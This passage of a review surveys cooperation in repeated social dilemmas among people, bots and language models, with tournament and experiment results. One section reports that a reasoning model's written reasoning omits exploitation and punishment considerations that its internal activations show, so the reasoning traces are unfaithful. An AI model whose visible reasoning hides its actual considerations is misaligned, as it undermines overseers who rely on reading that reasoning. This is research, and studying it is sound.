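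The unequal network was not a good test of whether hubs help. In theory, hubs help only if agents compare total earnings, but the pupils saw only earnings per link, because Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues did not want them to guess how many neighbours others had.

Showing total earnings might have made no difference, because the pupils did not seem to respond to earnings. Their next move depended on their own last move and on how many neighbours had cooperated. Pupils who had just cooperated were more likely to do so again if many neighbours had also cooperated. Those who had just defected were not and, if anything, cooperated less when more neighbours had cooperated. Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues call this pattern *moody conditional cooperation*. *Human behavior in Prisoner's Dilemma experiments suppresses network reciprocity* (Gracia-Lázaro, Cuesta and colleagues, 2012) presents a model built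 on this pattern, which gives the same level of cooperation on very different networks.

If people don't copy high earners, it is unclear why the rule worked on the rings. Rand and colleagues suggest that people may be willing to cooperate as long as they end up no worse off than if everyone defected. When b/c is above k, one cooperating neighbour is enough for that, because b is greater than kc. But this explanation does not fit the pupils, who stopped cooperating even though they lost nothing by cooperating with a defector and so could never end up worse off than if everyone defected.

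Reciprocity is another possible explanation, because players who must treat all their neighbours alike also need a higher b/c to gain from it when they have more neighbours. Rand and colleagues argue that repeated play alone cannot explain their results, because cooperation also fell among fixed neighbours when b/c was low. Those were the conditions in which reciprocity paid least, however, so their argument does not rule it out. The ring experiments are good evidence that b/c and k matter together, but weaker evidence that copying is the reason. (When Han, Battu and colleagues (2024), in *Static network structure cannot stabilize cooperation among Large Language Model agents*, repeated them with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the human pattern did not appear.)

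### People on changing networks

People cooperate more reliably when they can change neighbours often enough. For *Dynamic Social Networks Promote Cooperation in Experiments with Humans*, Rand, Arbesman and Christakis (2011) recruited about 800 volunteers online, according to The Harvard Crimson (2011). Cooperation declined on a fixed network, as the degree rule predicts for b/c = 2 and an average of 3.25 neighbours. It also declined when 10% of pairs could revise their link after each round, but stayed high when 30% could. Players tended to cut links to defectors and form links with cooperators, which gave everyone a reason to cooperate.

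By a rough calculation, the slower rate failed because cooperators had to wait too long for a chance to leave a defector. After each round, the computer picks some pairs at random, and one member of each pair decides whether to cut an existing link or create a missing one. When a cooperator and a defector are picked, the cooperator gets to decide only half the time. Cooperators therefore wait 20 rounds on average for a chance to leave at a rate of 10%, and about seven at 30%. Most people will start defecting well before 20 rounds have passed, because until they can leave, defecting is their only way to respond.

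Shirado, Fu and colleagues (2013), in *Quality versus quantity of social ties in experimental cooperative networks*, varied how often 1,529 people in 90 networks could change their links and found that cooperation was highest at intermediate rates. When links rarely changed, people accumulated as many as they could, including links to defectors. When links changed very often, defectors reattached themselves as quickly as cooperators could leave, and cooperators retaliated instead. Defectors could do this because one person could create a link without the other's agreement. This is the hit-and-run problem on a network, and it should be less severe where both sides have to agree to a new link.

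Being able to leave also changes how people respond to those around them. In *Contagion of Cooperation in Static and Fluid Social Networks*, Jordan, Rand and colleagues (2013) found that selfishness remained contagious on changing networks, but whether people started cooperating no longer depended on how their neighbours behaved. They suggest that a defector surrounded by defectors may still start cooperating to attract better partners. On a fixed network, a defector in that position would only lose points by switching.

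People also need to be able to choose their partners deliberately. *Short-Range Mobility and the Evolution of Cooperation* (Antonioni, Tomassini and Sánchez, 2015) let people move around a grid and found no noticeable effect on cooperation. Clusters of cooperators formed but dissolved within a few rounds, because those at the edges stopped tolerating the defectors beside them. Players who move away from a defector on a grid also leave every cooperator nearby, whereas cutting a link to a defector lets them keep all their other partners.

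### Bots that offer to change links

If people fail to cooperate because they can't leave defectors quickly enough, a machine could help by giving them more chances to leave. *Network Engineering Using Autonomous Agents Increases Cooperation in Human Groups* (Shirado and Christakis, 2020) tested this with simple bots. The experiment had 1,024 people in 64 groups of 16, with eight groups in each condition. They played for 30 rounds without knowing when the game would end. Cooperating cost 5 cents per neighbour and gave each neighbour 10 cents. People began with an average of 4.4 human neighbours, which is more than the benefit-to-cost ratio (b/c) of 2, so in theory cooperation would not be expected to last on a fixed network.

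In the main experiment, Shirado and Christakis added 16 bots, each linked to one person. The link-changing bots always cooperated, even with defectors. Each bot could offer its human neighbour the option to make or cut a link with another person, and the human could decline. These offers raised the share of pairs that could change their link after each round from 5% without bots to 16%. The bots differed only in which offers they made.

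| What the bots offered | Cooperation in the first round | Cooperation in the last round |
|---|---|---|
| No bots | 65.1% | 36.4% |
| To make or cut a link with a person chosen at random | 67.2% | 68.1% |
| To make a link with a cooperator | 69.9% | 31.7% |
| To cut a link with a defector | 60.4% | 79.4% |

The random offers stopped the decline in cooperation, so part of the bots' effect came from letting links change more often. Offers to cut links with defectors went further and raised cooperation from 60.4%. Some of that rise may be a recovery from an unusually low start, since the first-round average across the six main conditions was 68.2%, but the final level was well above that average too. Unlike an ordinary increase in the rate of change, these offers made it easier for people to leave defectors without making it equally easy for defectors to form new links.

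Offers of links with cooperators were meant to encourage defectors to cooperate, but a defector who accepts one earns another 10 cents a round without changing behaviour, as long as the new neighbour cooperates. The new neighbour pays 5 cents more for each round of cooperation and gets nothing back from the defector. Shirado and Christakis found that people were more likely to cooperate when more of their neighbours cooperated, but less likely the more neighbours they had. An extra link to a defector therefore makes a cooperator more likely to stop cooperating.

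Shirado and Christakis also tried bots that made no offers and either always cooperated or played tit-for-tat. Neither kind prevented the decline. This is unsurprising for tit-for-tat, because a person with 5.4 neighbours, including the bot, pays 27 cents to cooperate, and the bot's reply in the next round is worth only 10 cents. The bots that always cooperated gave people 10 cents whatever they did, so they created no incentive to cooperate. *Cooperation and Contagion in Web-Based, Networked Public Goods Experiments*, which reports an earlier set of experiments, also found that cooperation did not spread from neighbour to neighbour.

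Cutting links reduced their number at first, but people formed new ones, and by the last round the groups had about as many links as groups without bots. The bots also worked when participants knew which neighbours were bots and which offers came from bots.

In a second experiment, each of eight groups had a single bot with five links, about as many as the average person. The bot combined different kinds of offers to help clusters of cooperators form, and Shirado and Christakis report that even one bot could promote cooperation. *On the optimal integration of intelligent agents into network systems*, a theoretical paper by Fu, Chen and Christakis, suggests that adding more agents does not always increase cooperation, which was highest in their model when machines made up an intermediate share of the network.

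### A trained adviser

Shirado and Christakis wrote their bots' rules by hand. In *Scaffolding cooperation in human groups with deep reinforcement learning*, McKee, Tacchetti and colleagues (2023) instead trained an agent on simulated groups to recommend which links people should make or cut. They then tested the agent with 208 people in 13 groups of 16, who played for real money. These groups ended the game with 77.7% cooperation, compared with 42.8% in 11 groups of the same size on fixed networks.

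The trained agent moved defectors into small neighbourhoods where nearly everyone cooperated, rather than simply isolating them, and many then began to cooperate. The bots that offered links with cooperators had failed, but they could only add links. A defector who accepted their offers gained more people to exploit and would have had to give up more to cooperate, because the amount a cooperator gives up rises with each neighbour. The trained agent could also remove links, which kept the neighbourhood small and reduced what a defector had to give up to cooperate.

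The two results are not directly comparable. The groups without the trained agent had fixed links, while the groups without bots in Shirado and Christakis's experiment could already change some of theirs. Part of the 35-point gain may therefore come simply from letting links change. In 24 more groups, McKee and colleagues tested strategies that separate cooperators from defectors, and these are a better comparison for the agent's policy. Both experiments show that a machine can raise cooperation by changing who interacts with whom, and that a lenient policy towards defectors can work if it does not also give them more people to exploit.

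### People with a machine as their partner

When a machine takes part as a player, people may treat it worse than they would treat another person. Anwar and Georgalos (2026), in *Playing Against the Machine*, cite several experiments in which people cooperated less when they knew their partner was a machine. Psychologists call this gap the *machine penalty*. It is clearest in single-round games without communication, where people expect a machine to cooperate as much as a person would but exploit it more often and feel less guilty about doing so.

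Anwar and Georgalos tested whether conversation could close the gap. In their laboratory experiment, 234 people played with either another person or a chatbot based on OpenAI's language model GPT-5.2. Each participant played seven matches with T = 37, R = 30, P = 17, S = 0 and δ = 0.8. At these payoffs, permanent retaliation can sustain cooperation whenever δ is at least 0.35, well below the 0.8 used here.

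| Partner | Opportunity to chat | Rounds in which people cooperated |
|---|---|---|
| AI | None | 49% |
| AI | Once, before the match | 84% |
| AI | Before every round | 85% |
| Person | Before every round | About 8 points lower than with the AI |

A single conversation raised cooperation by 35 points, and further conversations added almost nothing. In an earlier experiment by Dvorak and Fehrler, whose design Anwar and Georgalos followed, people paired with other people did benefit from continuing to talk. There was probably less to discuss with the chatbot, because it cooperated in the first round of at least nine matches in ten and rarely defected first, so the two sides seldom needed to repair an agreement.

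With chat available, participants cooperated at least as much with the AI as with a person. The small gap in the AI's favour was no longer statistically significant in the last three matches. Anwar and Georgalos did not include pairs of people without chat, so their experiment cannot show whether there was a machine penalty that conversation removed. The 49% might be no lower than the rate for two people without chat.

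Conversation also changed the strategies people used. Without it, most participants either always defected or played grim trigger. When they could talk once before the match, constant defection disappeared and grim trigger became the most common strategy. When they could chat before every round, 40% of people paired with another person played tit-for-tat and 15% cooperated unconditionally, whereas 40% of those paired with the AI cooperated unconditionally and none played tit-for-tat.

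These percentages are less certain than they look, because a person who always cooperates and a person who plays tit-for-tat behave identically until the partner defects, and the AI seldom defected. Some of the people classified as unconditional cooperators might have retaliated if it had. Their messages are weak evidence of whether they would have, because participants carried out threats to punish only about half the time, though they nearly always kept promises to cooperate.

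The AI's behaviour most resembled tit-for-tat, although it punished a defection for longer than people did. When cooperation broke down, the person had almost always defected first. A cooperative, predictable AI partner therefore seems able to gain people's cooperation through conversation, but the experiment does not show how people would treat one that cheats.

People and learning agents also use different strategies in the same kind of game. Anwar and Georgalos describe a comparison by Kasberger, Martin, Normann and Werner in which both people and Q-learning agents cooperated more when the game was expected to last longer and when the reward for cooperation was higher. But the Q-learning agents cooperated less than people when cooperation was risky. They also rarely used grim trigger, one of the two strategies people most often adopt, and relied on win-stay lose-shift and a related strategy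 that people hardly ever use. So two populations can cooperate at similar rates and still respond very differently to a defector.

### Simulated groups of people and machines

Researchers at Michigan State University led by Christoph Adami simulated how different policies for AI might affect a mixed population, according to *How artificial intelligence can reduce selfish behavior and reshape society* in The Brighter Side of News. The study was entirely simulated, and its "people" were agents whose probability of cooperating evolved. These agents played public goods games in small groups in which AI agents had replaced some of the members. The team ran each condition 100 times and examined the population after 10,000 generations.

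Three policies governed the AI agents:

- **Always cooperate.** Total cooperation rose only in proportion to the number of AI agents, and the simulated people cooperated no more than before.
- **Let each person set the AI's behaviour.** The simulated people evolved to make the AI agents cooperate while defecting themselves, so the machines paid the costs and the people shared the benefits.
- **Copy the person.** The AI agents cooperated with the same probability as the person they played with, and cooperation became worthwhile at a much lower multiplier.

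A simplified version of the game shows why. Suppose five players can each put 1 point into a pot, which is multiplied by r and split equally among them. A player who contributes gets back r/5 of its own point, so it gains by contributing only if r is above 5. AI agents that always cooperate don't change that threshold, because they contribute regardless of what the player does. If two of the other four members copy the player, contributing adds 3 points to the pot, while the player gives up only 1. It gets back 3r/5, so it gains if r is above 1.67. If all four copy it, it gains whenever r is above 1, and the dilemma disappears.

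Copying resembles tit-for-tat, which did not help when Shirado and Christakis's bots used it with real people. But the AI agents in the simulation know exactly how likely a player is to cooperate, match that tendency in the same round, and can make up most of the group. In the experiment, each person had only one tit-for-tat bot among about five neighbours, and it responded a round late. The simulation also omits networks, reputation and the option to leave. Its least favourable result may apply more widely, since it requires only that people can instruct their machines to cooperate and still share the benefits when they themselves defect.

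## Language models facing one partner

A language model can play the repeated dilemma without practice because its training text contains a good deal about cooperation and this game. Its opening move, its response to a defection and whether it then returns to cooperation all matter to its partner. Results on all three differ widely between models, partly because of the choice of partners and the wording of the instructions.

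### Early results

Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2023), in *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models*, paired OpenAI's GPT-4 with a partner that defected only once. According to the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), GPT-4 then defected permanently, as the grim trigger strategy does, even if the partner later cooperated.

*Nicer than Humans* (Fontana, Pierri and Aiello, 2025) found friendlier behaviour in Meta's Llama 2 and Llama 3 and OpenAI's GPT-3.5. Each model played 100 rounds against partners that defected at random, some often and some rarely. All three models tended not to defect first. Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 seldom retaliated against partners that defected less than 30% of the time, while Llama 3 exploited any partner that did not always cooperate.

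These findings conflict less than they seem to, because an agent can be slow to defect first and still never forgive a defection, as in the grim trigger strategy. The findings also come from different models, and Llama 3 was no more tolerant than GPT-4.

The partners also differed. A random partner's next move does not depend on what the agent does, so tolerating its defections gains nothing. At the usual payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, an agent that always cooperates with a partner that defects 30% of the time earns 2.1 points a round, while one that always defects earns 3.8. The partner in Akata and colleagues' study was willing to cooperate again, so forgiving it could have restored mutual cooperation, worth 3 points a round. GPT-4 was told the number of rounds, and in theory a player with that information should always defect. That could justify its failure to forgive, but it would also have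 ruled out the earlier cooperation.

### Seven evolutionary tournaments

Payne and Alloui-Cros put newer models into populations with ten coded strategies, including tit-for-tat, grim trigger, win-stay lose-shift, a random player and "suspicious" tit-for-tat, which defects in the first round. The most elaborate was a Bayesian program that estimates which of four simple strategies its partner is using and plays the best reply.

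A standard tournament began with two copies of each of 12 agents. All 24 played one another in 276 matches, each of which ended by chance or after 30 rounds. Agents then gained or lost copies according to their scores, and the new population played again, for five phases in all. The older pair of models was GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Flash, and the newer pair was GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash. One tournament added a random player in every phase. The last tournament had four copies each of the newer pair, Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku, the Bayesian program and the random player.

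| Tournament | Chance of ending each round | Gemini's cooperation | GPT's cooperation | Copies of Gemini, start to end | Copies of GPT, start to end | Most numerous at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older models | 10% | 63.1% | 80.9% | 2 to 2 | 2 to 2 | Win-stay lose-shift (6) |
| Older models | 25% | 47.3% | 80.2% | 2 to 2 | 2 to 2 | Tit-for-tat (3) |
| Newer models | 10% | 85.2% | 87.6% | 2 to 2 | 2 to 3 | Bayesian (7) |
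| Newer models | 25% | 76.8% | 87.1% | 2 to 2 | 2 to 2 | No change |
| Newer models | 75% | 2.2% | 95.7% | 2 to 16 | 2 to 0 | Gemini (16) |
| Newer models, random players added | 10% | 84.4% | 87.3% | 2 to 3 | 2 to 2 | Bayesian and generous tit-for-tat (4 each) |
| Mostly language models | 10% | 92.5% | 95.7% | 4 to 6 | 4 to 3 | Bayesian and Gemini (6 each) |

Claude 3 Haiku cooperated 95.8% of the time in the last tournament and went from four copies to five.

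The models were usually competitive but not the top scorers. In the first six tournaments, they ranked between fourth and ninth on points per move. Most of the population changes are too small to mean much, since each tournament ran only once and a gain of one copy could easily be luck.

Payne and Alloui-Cros's reproduction rule offers a simpler explanation for the stability they found at a 25% chance of the game ending, which they call a sweet spot. The rule multiplies a strategy's number of copies by the square of its score relative to the average, then rounds to a whole number. A strategy with two copies therefore gains one only if it scores about 12% above average and loses one only if it scores about 13% below, so scores can differ noticeably without changing the population.

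### Gemini and GPT-4o mini in very short matches

The only dramatic result came from the 75% tournament, where no threat of retaliation can make cooperation worthwhile. Gemini 2.5 Flash almost always defected, while GPT-4o mini almost always cooperated and died out after two phases.

GPT-4o mini's mistake was mainly in its opening move. Three quarters of the matches lasted a single round, so most of its moves were first moves. It did retaliate when it had the chance. Payne and Alloui-Cros count five retaliations and report that it forgave 16.7% of the time, which together imply that it defected on five of the six occasions when a match continued after a partner had exploited it. (Five defections in 194 moves would make its cooperation rate 97.4%, so the published figures do not quite agree.)

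Scores late in the tournament were low despite Gemini's success. Its only surviving rival was suspicious tit-for-tat, which also opens with defection, so players in nearly every late match scored 1 point a round. Gemini averaged 2.207 points a move over the whole tournament, barely above GPT-4o mini's 2.171. GPT-4o mini played only in the first two phases, when there were still many cooperators.

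### How the models answered defection

Payne and Alloui-Cros calculated response profiles for the newer models, showing how often, as a percentage, each model cooperated after each outcome.

| Model and tournament | After mutual cooperation | After being exploited | After exploiting | After mutual defection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini, 10% | 99.2 | 15.5 | 33.3 | 8.9 |
| GPT-4o mini, 25% | 99.5 | 18.5 | 55.9 | 16.0 |
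| GPT-4o mini, 75% | 100 | 16.7 | – | – |
| GPT-4o mini, random players added | 99.3 | 23.4 | 45.1 | 11.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, 10% | 99.2 | 3.4 | 20.2 | 8.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, 25% | 98.1 | 1.7 | 12.8 | 12.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, 75% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, random players added | 99.1 | 11.0 | 18.8 | 6.5 |
| GPT-4o mini, mostly language models | 99.6 | 47.3 | 32.3 | 16.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, mostly language models | 99.2 | 9.1 | 15.9 | 15.1 |
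| Claude 3 Haiku, mostly language models | 98.7 | 62.6 | 64.7 | 39.7 |

Outside the 75% tournament, all three models almost always continued mutual cooperation once they had it. After a partner defected, Gemini rarely forgave, while Claude usually did. None of the models played like tit-for-tat, which always returns to cooperation after exploiting a partner. GPT-4o mini and Gemini mostly kept defecting instead, which is closer to grim trigger.

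These differences matter most when a model plays against a copy of itself. Suppose two copies are cooperating and one defects by accident. Both will cooperate in the next round only if the other copy forgives the defection and the first returns to cooperating. Based on the profiles from the last tournament, the chance of this is 0.626 × 0.647, or about 41%, for two copies of Claude. It is about 15% for GPT-4o mini and about 1% for Gemini.

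A profile also depends on the partners a model has met. GPT-4o mini forgave 15.5% of the time in one tournament with a 10% chance of ending and 47.3% of the time in another. The prompt contained only the rules, the chance of ending and the history with the current partner, so a model could respond only to that partner's moves. It may have forgiven an occasional defector more readily than a constant one. Payne and Alloui-Cros suggest instead that the models adapted to noisy surroundings or recognised that their rivals were sophisticated.

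### Newer models

Models from the same developer can differ widely in how often they cooperate. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, tested 25 models from seven developers. OpenAI's GPT-4o mini cooperated 50.3% of the time, but its successor GPT-5 Mini did so only 6.3% of the time. Google's rate rose from 8.3% for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 56.8% for Gemini 3 Flash. Payne and Alloui-Cros had described Gemini as ruthless and OpenAI as trusting, based on one or two small models from each company, and these later models do not fit those descriptions.

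The models played ten-round games and knew the length in advance. The prompts labeled the two moves with random letters. The table shows how often five of the models cooperated, as percentages.

| Model | All rounds | After partner cooperated | After partner defected | Round 1 | Round 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 71.5 | 92.8 | 4.5 | 100 | 56.9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 56.2 | 77.5 | 2.8 | 86.9 | 0 |
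| GPT-4.1 | 53.7 | 72.2 | 1.5 | 89.7 | 1.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 35.7 | 62.8 | 0.4 | 62.5 | 0 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 1.5 | 2.1 | 1.0 | 2.4 | 0.5 |

Most of the larger models cooperated on their first move, often cooperated after their partner did, and almost never cooperated right after a defection. GPT-5.4, which cooperated 48.4% of the time overall, did so after 64.8% of its partners' cooperative moves and 4.8% of their defections. Meta's Llama 3.3 70B was the oddest case because it cooperated more often after a defection (22.2%) than after cooperation (14.3%), so a partner would gain by defecting against it.

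Affonso separates Claude's "strict reciprocators" from Gemini's "grudge-holders" by how often they cooperated after a defection, and compares the grudge-holders to grim trigger. The evidence for this distinction is weak. Claude Opus 4.6 made about eight forgiving moves in 179, and Gemini 3 Pro made about five in 181. Neither tit-for-tat nor grim trigger cooperates right after a partner defects. They differ in what they do once the partner cooperates again. These figures do not isolate that difference, because they combine rounds after mutual cooperation with rounds after exploitation.

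The models differ more clearly in the last round, when retaliation is no longer possible. The Gemini 3 models always defected in that round, although Gemini 3 Pro had cooperated 54.1% of the time one round earlier. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated in 56.9% of last rounds, compared with the 10% to 20% that Affonso gives for people. A partner that knows the length of the game should therefore expect Gemini to defect at the end, and could exploit Claude by defecting then.

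The overall rates are hard to interpret because they combine ten games, several of which are not prisoner's dilemmas, such as public goods games and the choice of whether to visit a crowded bar. The nine largest models played each coded opponent only once per game and never played another model, while the smaller ones also played one another. Different partners may therefore explain part of any difference between a company's small and large models. This probably does not fully explain Claude's results, since the small Claude Haiku 4.5 also cooperated less after a partner cooperated (68.5% of the time).

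### Stakes, language and persona

Multiplying every payoff by the same positive number leaves the dilemma unchanged, so a player that cares only about its payoffs should behave the same way. *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (2025) describes a test of this with GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Mistral Large. *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (Han, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger test with five newer models. It used ten scales, from 0.01 to 1,000 times the original payoffs, and prompts in English, French, Vietnamese, Chinese and Arabic. Each model played ten-round games against itself and was told the number of rounds. There were 10,000 games in total.

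| Model | Cooperation at its least cooperative scale | Cooperation at its most cooperative scale |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 37% | 45% |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 44% | 68% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68% | 87% |
| Qwen3 235B | 40% | 49% |
| Grok 4.20 | 27% | 91% |

All five models responded to the scale of the payoffs, but in different ways. Grok mostly defected when the payoffs were tiny and mostly cooperated at ordinary stakes, while Qwen became slightly less cooperative as the stakes rose. The largest changes came at the low end, where the payoffs were fractions. An average over all five models would have hidden much of this, because some of the changes cancel out.

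The size of the effect also varied with the language of the prompt, by a factor of about two within each model. English prompts produced the largest effect in four of the five models. Han and colleagues warn against attributing these differences to culture, partly because the translations differ. All the prompts describe the payoffs as penalties, but the Arabic and Chinese versions then ask the model to maximise a reward.

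Each agent's prompt also included either "You are cooperative" or "You are selfish". This instruction often had the opposite of its intended effect. The table shows the cooperation rate under the cooperative instruction minus the rate under the selfish one, in percentage points.

| Model | When no payoff exceeded 1 | At larger stakes |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −22 | +21 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | −14 | +2 |
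| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | −46 | +22 |
| Qwen3 235B | −91 | −68 |
| Grok 4.20 | −44 | −30 |

Han and colleagues leave the cause open. One possibility is that the models sometimes read the penalties as rewards. At the original scale, each player gets a penalty of 2 if both cooperate and 6 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets no penalty and the cooperator gets 10. Read as rewards, these numbers still form a prisoner's dilemma, but with the two moves swapped. The move labeled cooperation now earns 10 rather than 6 if the partner defects, and 2 rather than 0 if the partner cooperates, so a selfish agent would choose it and a cooperative agent would not. If this happened, some of the moves counted as cooperation were attempts to defect.

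Han and colleagues also compared each agent's ten moves with four standard rules: always cooperate, always defect, tit-for-tat and win-stay lose-shift. Most games matched none of them exactly. For those games, a trained classifier chose the nearest rule, and it produced 94.6% of the tit-for-tat labels and 97.1% of the win-stay lose-shift labels. A claim that a model "plays tit-for-tat" usually means only that its moves look more like tit-for-tat than like the three alternatives. The models' next moves generally depended more on their own last move than on their partner's, which fits tit-for-tat poorly.

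### Recognising the textbook game

A model that recognises the prisoner's dilemma may repeat advice from its training data instead of reasoning from the payoffs. Researchers often try to prevent this by renaming the moves. The prompt in *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026) calls them blue and yellow and never mentions the dilemma. It also tells the model that it is a human with limited ability to compute optimal strategies, which could change how the model plays.

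Renaming the game may not keep a model from recognizing it. In *Impact of Task Phrasing on Presumptions in Large Language Models* (2026), GPT-4o inferred from the description alone that it was playing a repeated prisoner's dilemma. The experiment also included a version with flipped payoffs. According to one model's reasoning, each player served three years if both cooperated and one year if both defected, while a lone defector served no time and a lone cooperator served five years. This version is no longer a dilemma, because defection is better for each player and for both together.

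An agent that followed the payoffs would always defect in the flipped game. GPT-4o defected in 70% of first rounds when it answered directly and in 35% when it reasoned first. Mistral-Nemo, a smaller model, defected in no first rounds when it answered directly and in 15% when it reasoned first. For GPT-4o, writing out its reasoning seems to have strengthened the textbook association.

The flipped game is a better test of whether models are repeating memorized strategies than the evidence from Payne and Alloui-Cros, because in that game a memorized strategy and the payoffs lead to different moves. Payne and Alloui-Cros argue that memorization cannot explain their results, because the models faced unfamiliar opponents and uncertain endings and because Gemini and GPT-4o mini played differently after training on much the same literature. But a memorized rule such as tit-for-tat also works against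 unfamiliar opponents, and two models can learn different strategies from the same literature.

### Whether reasoning lowers cooperation

*Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (Li and Shirado, 2025) and *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues, 2025) reported that models trained to reason at length cooperate less than ordinary ones. Arguably, a model told to maximise its own points in a single-round game should defect, and better reasoning should make it more likely to work this out. Lower cooperation is a more serious failing in a repeated game with a partner that reciprocates, because defecting there loses points.

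In Affonso's repeated games, cooperation was not generally lower with reasoning. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 39.8% of the time without extended reasoning and 39.3% with it, and Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated 28.5% of the time without it and 26.5% with it. DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 cooperated slightly more than its ordinary model V3, at 36.6% compared with 31.0%. Only the DeepSeek comparison is relevant to the effect of training a model to reason, because the other two comparisons turn reasoning on in a finished model. R1 and V3 may also differ in other ways.

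Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube (2026), in *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games*, studied what happens while a model reasons. They had a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 play 50 games against each of five coded partners. The prompt gave the usual payoffs and a 70% chance of another round. In every round, they measured how likely the model was to cooperate if it had to answer before reasoning, and again after it had finished reasoning.

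| Partner | Best reply | Chance of cooperating before reasoning | Chance of cooperating after reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperates | Defect | 73% | 17% |
| Always defects | Defect | 66% | 6% |
| Random | Defect | 68% | 13% |
| Tit-for-tat | Cooperate | 71% | 35% |

The fifth partner was grim trigger, against which the best reply depends on whether the model has already defected.

Reasoning made the model defect more against all four partners in the table. This improved its average performance because defecting more was right against three of them, but it was wrong against tit-for-tat, the only partner that would have repaid cooperation. If each round has a 70% chance of being followed by another, an agent that always cooperates with tit-for-tat can expect 10 points in total, and one that always defects can expect 7.3.

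The mistake also reinforced itself. The model was given only the last ten rounds, and as mutual defections filled that record, it increasingly mistook tit-for-tat for a partner that always defects. The average chance of defection rose from 55% in the first ten rounds to 73% in the last ten. Returning to cooperation would still have earned more points. After a round of mutual defection, one unanswered cooperative move followed by lasting cooperation yields 7 points, while continued defection yields 3.3.

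### Whether the stated reasons cause the moves

Payne and Alloui-Cros collected a written reason for each of 31,949 moves and had two language models classify a tenth of the reasons. Gemini mentioned the length of the game in about 95% of the classified reasons, and GPT-4o mini in about 76%. In the tournament with a 75% chance of ending, Gemini mentioned it in 146 of 148 reasons, compared with three out of ten for GPT-4o mini. When the chance of ending was 10% or 25%, Gemini and GPT-4o mini both cooperated less on moves where their reasons discussed the partner.

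Payne and Alloui-Cros conclude that the models reach their decisions by writing out their reasons. Their best evidence comes from mistakes in those reasons. In the 75% tournament, Gemini cooperated in only one classified case where it mentioned the length of the game, and there it had calculated an expected length of four rounds instead of 1.33. In another game, GPT-4o mini cooperated after writing that both sides had always cooperated, although its partner had just defected.

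A model that first settled on a move and then justified it could produce the same patterns, including a miscalculation that happens to support the move. The link between discussing the partner and defecting could also arise because a partner's bad record prompts both. Some of the stated reasons also barely support the moves. For example, GPT-4o mini once noted the 75% chance that the match would end and then cooperated to build trust for later rounds.

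Tirapongprasert and colleagues have stronger evidence because they intervened in the model's reasoning. They stopped it after each sentence and made the model name its partner's strategy and choose a move. The model usually decided which strategy its partner was using before it settled on a move, and changes in this belief predicted later changes in its move better than changes in its move predicted later changes in the belief. The belief became stable 29% of the way through the reasoning when the partner always defected, but only after 88% when the partner played tit-for-tat. The choice of move typically became stable at 98%. Deleting certain sentences also changed what the model was likely to write next.

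The reasoning therefore seems to shape the move, but it can also lead the model to misidentify its partner's strategy. In 94.6% of the rounds where the model ended up misidentifying tit-for-tat, it had named the strategy correctly earlier and then reasoned its way to a different answer.

The model's written reasoning is also incomplete. Tirapongprasert and colleagues used the model's internal activity to estimate which words it was disposed to produce. Words related to exploitation appeared in these estimates but never in the written reasoning in about 74% of rounds, and the same was true of words about punishment in about 71%. A partner that could read the reasoning would therefore often see no mention of either.

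## Language models in populations without a network

How much a population cooperates depends on how a model treats each partner, which strategies meet, and which strategies users keep. The experiments in this section let any agent meet any other, so they are the baseline for judging whether a network helps.

In an early experiment of this kind in 2024, Aron Vallinder and Edward Hughes had language models play a donor game, in which one agent gives something up so that another gains more. The models' strategies changed over generations under selection. According to *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), each model in this experiment met only copies of itself and saw only the latest round from its partner's record and from the records of that partner's earlier partners. Later studies mixed different models and attitudes.

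### Strategies written in advance

Willis, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate*, asked GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet for complete strategies instead of single moves. The model described a strategy in words, after an instruction to be aggressive, cooperative or neutral, and GPT-4o turned the description into a Python program. There were 25 programs for each combination of model, attitude and style of prompt. They played matches of 1,000 rounds at the usual payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. With the plainest prompt, GPT-4o's programs earned these averages per round:

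| Opponent | Aggressive programs earned | Cooperative programs earned | Neutral programs earned |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Aggressive** | 1.81 | 1.55 | 1.55 |
| **Cooperative** | 2.09 | 3.00 | 2.99 |
| **Neutral** | 2.26 | 2.99 | 2.99 |

The cooperative and neutral programs were hard to tell apart. Both tended to open with cooperation and then play roughly tit-for-tat. The aggressive programs usually opened with defection. They outscored their partners but earned far less than two cooperative programs earned together.

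Willis and colleagues then let the attitudes compete in populations of 12, in which everyone played everyone. After each tournament, a copy of one player replaced a player picked at random, and high earners were more likely to be copied. This continued until only one attitude remained. If payoffs made no difference, the share of runs in which each attitude took over would match its starting share of the population. The table shows how often the aggressive attitude took over in 100 runs, with and without a 10% chance of each move being flipped.

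| Model and prompt | 4 of 12 aggressive at the start | Same, with errors | 8 of 12 aggressive at the start | Same, with errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance alone | 33% | 33% | 67% | 67% |
| GPT-4o, plain | 14% | 16% | 66% | 59% |
| GPT-4o, after criticising its own draft | 19% | 28% | 49% | 63% |
| GPT-4o, starting from a real-world story | 13% | 23% | 35% | 60% |
| Claude, plain | 4% | 15% | 36% | 41% |
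| Claude, after criticising its own draft | 16% | 37% | 50% | 60% |

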